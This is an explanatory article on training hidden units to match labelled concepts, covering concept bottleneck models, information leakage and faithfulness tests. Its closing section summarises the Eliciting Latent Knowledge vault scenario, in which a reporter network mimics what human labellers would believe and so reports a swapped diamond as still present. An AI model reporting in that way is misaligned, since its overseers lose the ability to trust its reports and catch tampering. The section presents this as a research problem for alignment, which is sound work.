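# Faithfulness of interpretability features trained to match known facts

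## What it means to train a hidden unit to match a known value

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers. For example, a network that identifies birds takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous list, and the last layer gives a probability for each species. Each entry in the lists between the input and the output is a hidden unit, and its value for a particular photograph is its activation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. People write these answers, called labels, beforehand.

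This procedure does not assign a meaning to any hidden unit. If the loss depends only on species, a unit will come to represent whatever mixture of colour, shape and background helps predict species, and someone who finds that the unit has a value of 0.83 cannot tell what that value measures.

One response is to pick a unit and decide in advance what it should hold. Suppose the designers want a unit that outputs 1 when the bird's wings are black and 0 when they are not. "Has black wings" is then a concept, a property that people can name and label. The designers label the training photographs for wing colour as well as species, and they add a second penalty, the concept loss, for disagreement between the unit and the wing label. A common penalty is −ln p when the label is 1 and the unit outputs p, so an output of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.3. In the simplest arrangement,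 training lowers both penalties at once:

total loss = species loss + λ × wing loss

where λ sets how much the wing label counts. A unit that comes out of such training is a supervised unit.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the annotations were noisy, the researchers set each attribute by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got that label. The "known value" is therefore a fact about the species. A crow photographed head-on with its wings hidden still has the label 1 for black wings, and a unit that outputs 1 matches the label even though the photograph doesn't show the wings. In the paper's knee x-ray data, radiologists graded ten clinical features on each image, so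 those labels describe the image itself.

Language models can be trained in the same way. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes a model with certain positions in its hidden state reserved for chosen features. Each reserved position has a target, which is a fixed positive value when its feature is active and zero otherwise. The penalty is the mean squared difference from that target, taken over every layer.

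### Found, fitted or trained

People also name hidden values without changing how the network is trained. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the guiding idea that the first network may store its features as overlapping directions, which the autoencoder should separate into individual entries. The autoencoder is trained without labels, and someone names an entry afterward by studying the inputs that activate it or comparing it with existing annotations.

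Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, make that comparison systematic. They treat each entry as either on or off and look for the entry or small group of entries whose pattern best overlaps a human annotation. A group may be needed because a concept like "striped belly" can split into one entry for stripes and another for the belly region. They also warn that an entry or group can match well because it responds to things that occur together with the concept, or to the photograph's background.

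A probe is trained on labels but does not change the network. For example, a researcher can freeze a trained bird classifier, record its activations on photographs with known wing colour, and train a small classifier to predict wing colour from those activations. Removing this probe does not affect the bird classifier's species predictions.

Training a supervised unit on the wing labels changes the network itself. *AlignSAE* (2025) is one mixed case. It uses a sparse autoencoder with one labelled slot per concept and another 10,000 or 100,000 free slots for everything else. The labels are used to train the autoencoder, which still takes its input from the activations of a separate language model.

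One reason to train with concept labels is that, without them, users must work out what each learned concept means, as *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) points out. Supervised methods name each concept before training starts, but they require an enormous amount of human annotation. Another reason is that a network trained only on species may not form a concept of black wings, which is part of Koh and colleagues' case for teaching it directly.

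People can also inspect the unit's value and correct it. A radiologist can check whether the unit for "bone spur" is high on a given x-ray. If she sees that the apparent spur is an image artefact, she can set the unit to zero and let the rest of the network recompute the arthritis grade. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that, even when there is no mistake to correct, an expert can give the model a hint, such as the presence of bone spurs, in a vocabulary they share, whereas editing the pixels to the same effect would be hopeless.

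Causal claims about supervised units are about what happens inside the network, because editing a unit's value does not change the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis very well without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then improve its arthritis grade, even though producing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

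### Four claims in one phrase

At a minimum, calling the black-wings unit interpretable means that its value agrees with the labels, high on photographs with black-winged birds and low on others. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this agreement "concept fidelity". It is easy to measure, and the concept loss trains for it directly.

People who hear that a unit was trained to match a concept will probably assume that it encodes only that concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish a unit that encodes all of its concept from one that encodes only its concept. The ordinary concept loss rewards a unit for encoding all of its concept but doesn't limit what else it encodes. In the worst case, they note, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

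Even a single number can hold extra information. For example, a unit might output 0.97 for crows and 0.91 for a black-winged blackbird. Both values round to 1, so both agree with the label, but a later layer that receives the unrounded number can tell the two birds apart. This information beyond what the concept's label contains is called leakage. Almudévar and colleagues write its absence as I(Z; X | C) = 0, which means that once the label C is known, the unit's value Z gives no further information about the photograph X.

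A hidden unit can represent a concept without computing it from the part of the input that the concept describes. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) argued in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that a wing concept should correspond to the wing in the image. But if beaks and wings are correlated in the training photographs, a unit could encode only whether a bird's wings are black and still compute this from the beak.

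Training a unit to match its labels does not ensure that the model's output depends on that unit. Koh and colleagues describe networks in which one branch predicts concepts from the photograph and another predicts the species from the photograph. In such a network, the black-wings value can be perfectly accurate, but changing it will not affect the species prediction. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, predicts the labelled concepts first and computes its output from them. Some designs fall in between, computing the output from both the concepts and a side channel that bypasses them. To check for dependence, Espinosa Zarlenga uses intervenability, a measure of whether the final answers improve as someone replaces more of the model's concept values with the true ones.

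Finally, people who rely on the unit usually assume that all of this will hold on new inputs. The unit that reads beaks will do well on every familiar species but fail on a bird with a crow's beak and white wings. Held-out photographs may not reveal the problem if they share the same regularities, a caveat Koh and colleagues gave about their own use of concept accuracy. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat whether a finding carries over to new inputs as a separate question with its own assumptions. That question applies to findings about what the output depends on as much as to findings about accuracy.

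### Plausible and faithful explanations

"The network answered 'crow' because the black-wings unit was at 0.97" sounds like an explanation but may not describe how the network reached its answer. This concern predates most work on supervised units. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Its cautionary example is a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise defined plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether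 the interpretation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that tests of faithfulness should not use labels supplied by people. Such labels record what the model ought to do, so using them shifts the evaluation back towards plausibility. This is a problem for supervised units, because concept accuracy is measured against such labels. If the argument is taken strictly, matching the black-wings label on nearly every photograph shows only that a unit is plausible.

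That criticism seems right about the network's reasoning but a little too harsh about the name. Human labels cannot show that the output depended on the unit. Whether "black wings" is a fitting name, though, is partly a question about what people mean by black wings, and it is hard to see how to answer that without asking them.

Designing the unit into the network does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified by the same standards as an explanation produced after training. They doubted that any explanation would be faithful in every case, and they wanted measures of how faithful an explanation is, which might vary across tasks or regions of the input space. Their distinction is still in use. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness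 an "open validation problem" because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026), from Guide Labs, which builds language models around labelled concepts, analyses faithfulness by dividing a concept into two components. The model variable is what the network computes with, such as an activation. The semantic card is what a person reads: a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words.

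Causal faithfulness concerns the variable, and it has three conditions:

- The variable is part of the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation predicts how an edit to the variable will change the output, before anyone runs the edited network. The predicted and observed changes may differ by at most a stated tolerance ξ.
- Training has prepared the network for edits of that kind, so that its response is not an extrapolation to states it has never been in.

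Madsen and colleagues call the middle condition "agreement", but they don't mean agreement between a unit and its labels. Suppose the crow score is a weighted sum of concept values in which the black-wings unit has a weight of 2. Lowering the unit from 0.9 to 0.1 should lower the crow score by 1.6. In a network whose last step is a sum like this one, the prediction is exact by algebra (ξ = 0), whatever the unit encodes. It would still be exact if someone renamed the unit "yellow beak". So a network can satisfy this condition by design without that establishing what its units encode.

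Semantic faithfulness concerns the card, whose description must accurately state what the variable encodes. It also requires the named concepts together to account for at least a stated fraction of the model's prediction, with the remainder reported. This second requirement, coverage, applies to the whole set of units, so meeting it is weak evidence about any single unit.

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the gap between causal and semantic faithfulness with a variable that encodes "sports" plus hidden information about gender. The explanation is causally faithful because it correctly predicts what happens to the output when someone changes the variable. It is not semantically faithful because the card "sports" leaves out gender. An editor who turns the unit down to get less sport in a text may also be changing how the text treats men and women, and couldn't tell this from the card. The blackbird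 at 0.91 is a smaller example of the same problem.

The definition only partly matches what people mean by an interpretable unit. Agreement with labels and freedom from extra content both concern whether the unit's description is accurate, while dependence of the output on the unit concerns its causal role. The definition covers new inputs less well. Its condition about training applies to edits the network has been prepared for and doesn't guarantee how the unit will behave on unfamiliar inputs, such as a bird unlike those in the training data.

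Researchers gather evidence on this in three main ways. Probing measures how well a small classifier can recover a property from the network's hidden values. Ablation measures how much removing a unit, direction or channel changes the output. Intervention sets a unit to a chosen value while the network runs and measures the resulting output. Joshi and colleagues place probing on the lowest rung of a ladder due to Judea Pearl, a theorist of causal inference, because a probe shows only association. Ablation and intervention are one rung higher because both change something and record the effect. A successful probe for black wings supports the claim that wing colour is recoverable from a layer, but not that the network uses it. An edit that lowers the crow score does support a claim about use, but only for that edit on those photographs, and wing colour may still reach the output by another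 path.

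## How supervised units are built and trained

The most direct way to make an output depend on supervised units is to give it no other source of information. Koh and colleagues did this by dividing the network into two functions. The encoder g takes the input x, such as a photograph, and computes one value for each of k concepts. The label predictor f takes only those k values and computes the output ŷ:

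ŷ = f(g(x))

For the birds, g was an existing image classifier that the researchers trained further to output 112 concept values, and f was a single linear layer that turned those values into scores for 200 species. For the knees, g produced ten values and f was a small three-layer network. Designers can convert most image classifiers into this form by resizing one layer to k units and adding a concept loss that ties each unit to one concept. After training, nobody has to supply concept labels, because g computes the values. The idea was already over a decade old in 2020. Koh and colleagues cite systems from 2009 that used named attributes to recognise faces and identify animals. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems.

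With k concepts, the combined penalty becomes

total loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here y is the correct output and cⱼ is the label for concept j. L_Y is the task loss, the penalty for predicting the wrong species or arthritis grade, and L_Cⱼ is the concept loss for unit j. Koh and colleagues minimised these losses together in one version of the model and separately in two others. This choice greatly affects what the units can learn to encode.

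### Which losses reach the units

Training changes a unit through gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to a unit measures how much the loss would change if the unit's value rose slightly. The training algorithm uses this gradient to adjust the encoder so that the unit's value moves in the direction that lowers the loss. If no gradient from the task loss reaches a unit, the task loss does not affect what that unit encodes.

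Independent training fits the two functions separately. The encoder learns to predict concept labels from photographs, while the label predictor learns to predict species from the true concept labels. Only the concept loss trains the supervised units. The designers then join the two functions, so the label predictor receives the encoder's estimates instead of the true labels. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes how a label predictor trained on exact 0s and 1s then has to work with probabilities, such as 0.7, at test time.

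Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way and then freezes it. The label predictor trains on the encoder's actual outputs, so it can adapt to them, for example by giving less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. The task loss still doesn't reach the units, but the label predictor can exploit any extra information that the encoder happens to leave in their values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that researchers have found leakage under both sequential and joint training.

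Joint training fits both functions at once, and each unit receives two gradients:

gradient at unit j = ∂L_Y/∂ĉⱼ + λ ∂L_Cⱼ/∂ĉⱼ

where ĉⱼ is the unit's value. A made-up case shows how unequal they can be. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a crow a probability of 0.6 for "crow" and 0.4 for "blackbird". The black-wings unit has a weight of 2 in the crow score and 1 in the blackbird score, and it already gives a probability of 0.97 for black wings. In Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, f receives the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. The gradient of the concept loss at that logit is 0.97 − 1 = −0.03, and the λ of 0.01 that they used for birds shrinks it to −0.0003. The gradient of the task loss is (0.6 − 1) × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.4, more than a thousand times as large.

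Both gradients push the crow's value up. If a photograph of a blackbird gets a probability of 0.4 for "crow" and 0.6 for "blackbird", the task gradient is +0.4, which pushes the value down, and the opposing gradient from the concept loss has a magnitude of at most 0.01. Training therefore raises the unit's value for crows and lowers it for blackbirds until the species predictions improve and the task gradient shrinks. The unit now helps to separate the two birds, even though both have the label 1 for black wings.

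Koh and colleagues chose λ to maximize task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and settled on 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The bird objective adds up 112 concept losses, so their combined weight is about 1, although each unit's own loss has a weight of only 0.01. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit, and approaches training an ordinary network with a narrow layer as λ goes to zero. With λ at 0.01 on the knees, the learned values matched the true concepts less well.

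*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) plots this effect in a toy task whose output is 1 if either of two concepts is present. With independent training and binary values, the unit for one concept gave values close to 0 or 1, like its labels, apart from a cluster of uncertain cases near 0.5. With joint training and λ = 1, its values also varied with the other concept and with the output. With joint training and λ = 0.01, the distribution of its values resembled the output's more than that of the concept it was supposed to represent.

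### The 2020 results

The table below gives the errors Koh and colleagues report on held-out images. Knee errors are root mean squared errors, and the arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3. Bird errors are the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
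| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concept labels | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |
| Concept loss but no bottleneck | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

On the knee data, all three bottleneck versions did at least as well as the standard network, and the sequential version matched it with about a quarter of the data. On the bird data, the independent and sequential models had species error rates about 6.5 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and joint training closed most of that gap.

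The label predictor's adaptation to the encoder's mistakes seems unlikely to explain the recovery, because sequential training allows the same adaptation and did no better than independent training. The gain appeared only when the task loss could reach the encoder. Better concept predictions may explain some of it, but concept error fell by only 0.3 points, while species prediction improved by more than 4 points.

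In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) retrained several versions of the bottleneck model on the birds. Joint and independent models with probabilities as concept values had the same average concept accuracy, 95.6%, but the joint model identified species with 70.8% accuracy and the independent model with 63.9%. Concept accuracy evidently didn't measure whatever made the joint model better. Their network without concepts reached 91.9% species accuracy, a far larger gap than the small one Koh and colleagues found in 2020, so the earlier result is probably not a safe guide to other training set-ups.

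The bird labels are the same for every bird of a species, and Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) note in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that these labels predict the species perfectly. An encoder could therefore recognise a crow by any cue, including its background, and output the crow's 112 attributes. Independent training keeps the task loss from affecting the units, but it can't prevent this because the concept labels identify the species. By contrast, two knee x-rays with the same grade can have different concept labels.

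### A concept loss without a bottleneck

The last row of the table describes the two-branch network from the previous section, where the concept loss is only an auxiliary loss. Its gradients change the early layers that both branches share, so the concept labels influence what the network learns. But deleting the concept branch after training would not change any species prediction.

This network made the fewest species errors of all. Concept labels can evidently improve a network's predictions even when the supervised units don't contribute to them, so better task accuracy after adding a concept loss is not evidence that the output uses the units. A bottleneck forces all information that reaches the output to pass through the concept values, but it doesn't determine how much weight f gives to each one, and a unit with zero weight affects the output no more than one in a separate branch.

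### Hard and soft values

Designers also choose the form in which f receives the concept values. A hard value is 0 or 1, usually a probability rounded at 0.5. A soft value is the probability itself, and some models pass the logit instead. In the earlier example, a crow at 0.97 and a blackbird at 0.91 both become 1 as hard values. Their probabilities differ by 0.06, but their logits are about 3.5 and 2.3, a difference that a linear label predictor can easily use.

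When Koh and colleagues gave f probabilities instead of logits in the joint bird model, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that squeezing the values between 0 and 1 makes training harder. Losing useful differences between high values could also have contributed, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

The names can mislead because papers define them differently. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) calls a model hard if its label predictor accepts only binary values at test time. Parisini and colleagues also require independent training. No leakage can occur under their definition, because the task loss never shapes the units and rounding removes the fine differences. But *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that even hard values can pass on unintended information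 through irrelevant concepts, and Sinha and Zhang report that hard values leak more than soft ones.

Sinha and Zhang's claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of this literature, which mostly treats rounding as a remedy. Still, the training regime matters as much as the rounding. A hard unit can carry only one bit, but under joint training the task loss can influence which photographs get a 1, and 112 bits together can carry a lot of information.

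Hard values usually reduce accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the drop in accuracy when they are combined with independent training to the encoder and label predictor being unable to exchange information while they learn. On a set of animal photographs with 50 classes, Galliamov and colleagues measured 83.6% accuracy for hard independent models, 87.6% for soft joint models and 89.3% for a network without concepts. The two concept models again had identical concept accuracy, 97.9%.

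### A vector for each concept

A single number leaves little room for anything that helps the task but is missing from the labels. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room by representing it with a vector, a short list of m numbers. From each photograph, their model computes two vectors for "has black wings": c⁺ for the state in which the concept is present and c⁻ for the state in which it is absent. A small scoring function takes both and outputs a probability p̂ that the wings are black. The label predictor receives the mixture

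ĉ = p̂ c⁺ + (1 − p̂) c⁻

For example, if c⁺ = (3, 1), c⁻ = (−1, 2) and p̂ = 0.9, the mixture is (2.6, 1.1). A user who knows that the wings are black can set p̂ to 1, so that f receives c⁺. To prepare the model for such corrections, the researchers replaced each p̂ with its true label with probability 0.25 during training. After a replacement, the task loss updates only the vector for the correct state, while the concept loss still updates both.

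The model gained most when the concept labels were few or incomplete. On celebrity photographs with six labelled concepts and 256 classes, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On one synthetic task, models with a vector per concept beat models with one number per concept by up to 45 points, even though all predicted the concepts about equally well.

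However, the concept loss checks only p̂, and f never receives p̂ alone. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so two birds with p̂ = 1 can pass different information to the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, for "has white wings", photographs with similar vectors tended to show the same kind of bird, which they took as a sign of a richer, hierarchical representation. Parisini and colleagues object that a vector trained only to predict a yes-or-no label can hold plenty of information about the task, and that the design favours accuracy over interpretability. Their objection seems weightier for faithfulness, because the number a user inspects doesn't determine the information used to compute the output.

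### Incomplete labels and side channels

These designs all respond to the fact that the labelled concepts rarely contain everything the task needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body that the biopsy concepts don't cover. A model restricted to those concepts must either perform worse or encode the missing information some other way.

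Espinosa Zarlenga writes the completeness requirement as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concept labels C are known, the input X should provide almost no further information about the correct output Y. He considers incomplete labels typical, partly because it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need.

A side channel carries the missing information separately from the concepts. The output becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a list of values that the network computes from the input without concept labels. The simplest version, a hybrid model, adds unlabelled units beside the supervised ones. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes a 2022 model by Havasi and colleagues that combines hard concept values with a side channel, so that it can learn the additional information explicitly, and predicts each concept based on the others.

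Koh and colleagues had already recognised that the side channel may compute wing colour too, in which case changing the black-wings unit alters only one of two copies. The function f could even make no use of the supervised units, and the model would then behave like one that uses the labels only for an auxiliary loss. There is a similar risk in language models with a few hidden-state positions reserved for labelled features, because later layers also receive the unreserved positions.

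Marcou and colleagues designed their model to keep the two routes consistent. It treats the concept values and the unlabelled values as jointly Gaussian and estimates how strongly each pair varies together. If an unlabelled value tends to rise with "black wings", then correcting the black-wings value also shifts the unlabelled value, by an amount determined by their estimated covariance. A further loss penalises wrong outputs when every concept has its true value, to discourage the model from relying only on the side channel. The researchers report that accuracy improves on tasks with incomplete labels and that corrections remain effective. The unlabelled values still have no names, though, and a user can't check what they add.

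### Adding concepts to a finished network

Training a bottleneck from scratch requires concept labels for every training image. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this by starting from a network that others had already trained and leaving it unchanged. To find a direction for "stripes", they ran 50 pairs of images with and without stripes through the network and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The vector v perpendicular to that boundary represents stripes. For a new image with activations a, the concept value is

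⟨a, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

which measures how far a extends in the direction of v. They then trained a new label predictor on these values, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at or near zero so that people can read the rest.

Each concept value here is essentially a probe's output. The method is distinctive because a new predictor depends only on the probes. As in sequential training, gradients from the task do not change v. The result explains the new predictor's outputs, but the original classifier may have reached its answers in another way.

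With eight concepts for skin lesions, the new model scored 0.947 at separating malignant from benign cases, compared with 0.963 for the original, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. To reduce this loss, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a side channel, a second predictor that takes the full activations and adds its scores to those from the concepts. This raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.0%. They froze the concept part before training the side channel, so a user can remove the side channel and see how well the concepts perform alone.

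Experts can supply the labels, as the radiologists did for the knees. Labels can also come from an auxiliary dataset, a separate collection of images that people have already labelled. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concepts for everyday images from one called Broden. They also tried an approach that needs no labelled images, using CLIP, a vision-language model that maps images and text into the same space. The vector for "stripes" is then CLIP's encoding of that word. This raised the concept-only accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0%, but they caution that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of some melanomas.

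*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) automated the choice of concepts as well. According to the summary in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the designers ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class. They discard phrases that are longer than 30 characters or too close to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images. They then fit a projection from the frozen network so that each unit's pattern of values across the images resembles CLIP's pattern for the concept. Tan et al. (2024) explain in *Explain via Any Concept* that a related method, LaBo, uses CLIP's image and text encoders and learns only the weights between concepts and classes.

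Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how much the source of labels matters. They used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every true concept. When they learned the concept directions from visually different images, the projection was 98% accurate on those images but only 77% accurate on the shapes. The trained label predictor still classified the shapes perfectly, which hid the failure. When they replaced it with the correct rule for assigning classes from true concepts, classification accuracy dropped to 21%.

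Labels from vision-language models had a different weakness, which was systematic error. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped 25% of the true labels at random, the fitted units still reached 98% concept accuracy, because random mistakes largely cancel out. With labels from CLIP, concept accuracy was 56%. CLIP's mistakes were systematic, like those of a labeller that reports a boat wherever there is water, and a projection can learn such a pattern as if it were the concept. The test used artificial shapes, which differ from the natural photographs these models are trained on, so the size of the failure may be different on ordinary images. In either setting, measuring agreement with the labels would not have revealed the failure, because the labels were wrong.

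The designs therefore leave different things open:

| Design | What it enforces by construction | What remains to test |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary concept loss | The concept labels shape the shared layers; the output cannot depend on the concept branch | Whether the output uses the same information elsewhere in the network |
| Independent training, hard values | The output depends only on k yes-or-no values; the task loss never reaches the units | Whether each unit responds to the right part of the input, and how well f handles the encoder's mistakes |
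| Sequential training, soft values | All information passes through the concept values; the task loss never reaches the units | Whether f exploits differences between values that share a label |
| Joint training, soft values | All information passes through the concept values | What the task loss has added to each unit |
| Concept embedding model | All information passes through vectors assigned to concepts | What the vectors carry beyond the displayed probability |
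| Bottleneck with a side channel | The label predictor receives the concept values along with other information | Whether the output depends on the concepts, and whether the side channel duplicates them |
| Post-hoc model without a side channel | A new label predictor uses only projections of a frozen network's activations | Whether the projections fit the concepts on the task's own images, and whether the original network used them |
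| Label-free model | The same restriction, with a concept list and labels from other models | Whether the labels are correct, and whether their errors are systematic |

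## What theory says agreement with labels can guarantee

Even if the black-wings unit agrees with its label on every photograph in the data, we can conclude much less about the unit's meaning than the name "black wings" suggests. How much we can conclude is partly a mathematical question.

### Counting the extra information

Information theory measures leakage in bits. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about Y, and the mutual information I(A;Y) is how much knowing A reduces that uncertainty on average. If Y is one of four equally common species, H(Y) is 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions identify the species.

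Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where Ĉ is the unit's value, C is the concept label and Y is the correct output. In other words, the unit carries more information about the species than the wing label does. Here is a made-up case in which the unit gives the same value for every photograph of a species:

| Species | Label for "black wings" | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|
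| Crow | 1 | 0.97 |
| Blackbird | 1 | 0.91 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0.08 |
| Swan | 0 | 0.03 |

Every value of the unit rounds to the right label, so concept accuracy is 100%. The label narrows four species down to two, which is 1 bit of information, but the unit's value identifies the exact species, which is 2 bits.

A linear label predictor can use the extra bit. If it gives each species the score 2mx − m², where x is the unit's value and m is that species' value in the table, the species whose m is nearest to x always scores highest. At x = 0.91, blackbird scores 0.828 and crow 0.825. So a model whose only visible concept is wing colour can tell all four birds apart.

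A stronger concept loss would not rule this out. The average loss here is about 0.06. If the four values were 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.0002 and 0.0001, the loss would be about 0.00015, but the unit would still carry 2 bits, because mutual information depends on whether the values differ, not on how far apart they are. But a label predictor would need very large weights to exploit such small differences, and a little noise would erase them. The calculation gives the information available to the predictor, which may be more than it uses.

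Parisini and colleagues divide the excess by H(Y) to get a score, which is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 here. If the unit carries less information about the output than the label does, they set the score to zero, because the shortfall suggests poor concept learning rather than leakage.

The score compares only amounts of information, so it can miss a difference in content. A unit that separated the large birds (crow and swan) from the small ones would carry 1 bit about the species, the same as the wing label, and would score zero. But it would match the wing label only half the time, so a zero score means little without high concept accuracy. When the unit always rounds to the right label, the excess is exactly I(Ĉ;Y | C), the information about the species that remains once the label is known. Requiring this excess to be zero is a weaker test than Almudévar and colleagues' condition, under which the unit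 can carry no further information about the photograph. A unit whose value varies with the brightness of the picture fails their condition but has no task leakage if brightness is unrelated to species.

Information about other concepts can leak in too. Parisini and colleagues detect this inter-concept leakage by comparing two supervised units with their two labels:

I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))

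Another concept, "larger than a pigeon", is true of crows and swans. Among these four species, size and wing colour are independent, so the right-hand side is zero. If the size unit always outputs the correct 0 or 1, the four-level wing unit completely determines its value, and the left-hand side is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The extra bit counts both here and as task leakage, so adding the two scores would count it twice. Parisini and colleagues consider task leakage the main problem because it directly improves the model's predictions. They suggest that inter-concept leakage can work as a backup, since one unit can supply information that another has got wrong.

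Rounding removes the leakage in this example. A hard unit that agrees with its label on every input equals the label, so it carries no extra information. Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by construction, but their formula can give a positive score when units make mistakes. Suppose only crows have a certain concept, so that its label carries 0.81 bits about the species. A hard unit that also outputs 1 for every blackbird carries 1 bit and gets a positive score, though it would be fair to call that unit wrong rather than leaky. Exact agreement guarantees a score of zero, but real units rarely agree exactly with their labels.

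Leakage may not always be harmful; Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is benign when the labelled concepts are incomplete. Concept accuracy is a poor guide to how much leakage a model has. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that concept accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated in models that learn concepts from vision-language models.

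### Different functions that fit the same labels

A leaky unit encodes its concept plus something else. A unit can also match every label while encoding a different property altogether, like the unit that detects beaks instead of wings. This can happen because many functions fit any finite set of labelled examples, and those functions may give different outputs on unlabelled ones.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more troubling hypothetical case, in which an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. One network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor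 must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal values.

The designers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation. They train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" about scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The reporter's output is in effect a supervised unit for the concept "the diamond is still there".

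Christiano and colleagues describe two functions that the reporter could learn. To make them precise, they assume that both the predictor and the human labellers reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by probabilities:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is. The translator searches the points for the diamond and reports its location.
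- The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions. It computes what a person would conclude from them.

People can tell what happened in the training scenes, so both functions always answer correctly and have identical loss. But when a thief has swapped the diamond and fooled the camera, the translator outputs "no" and the simulator outputs "yes".

If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the concept loss is lower for the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Similarly, if radiologists tend to mistake a certain x-ray artefact for a bone spur, a unit that represents "a radiologist would report a spur here" will match their labels better than a unit that represents actual spurs.

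However good the labels become, some function that predicts the labelling process will fit them as well as the translator does. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to improve the labels. Someone who operates the vault and deliberately tampers with it can label the scenes correctly even when an observer would be fooled. This rules out a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that checks for every trick a person could think of, which would still miss tampering based on physics that no person understands. They also considered AI assistants that improve the labellers' understanding, but a reporter could then simulate the better-informed labellers.

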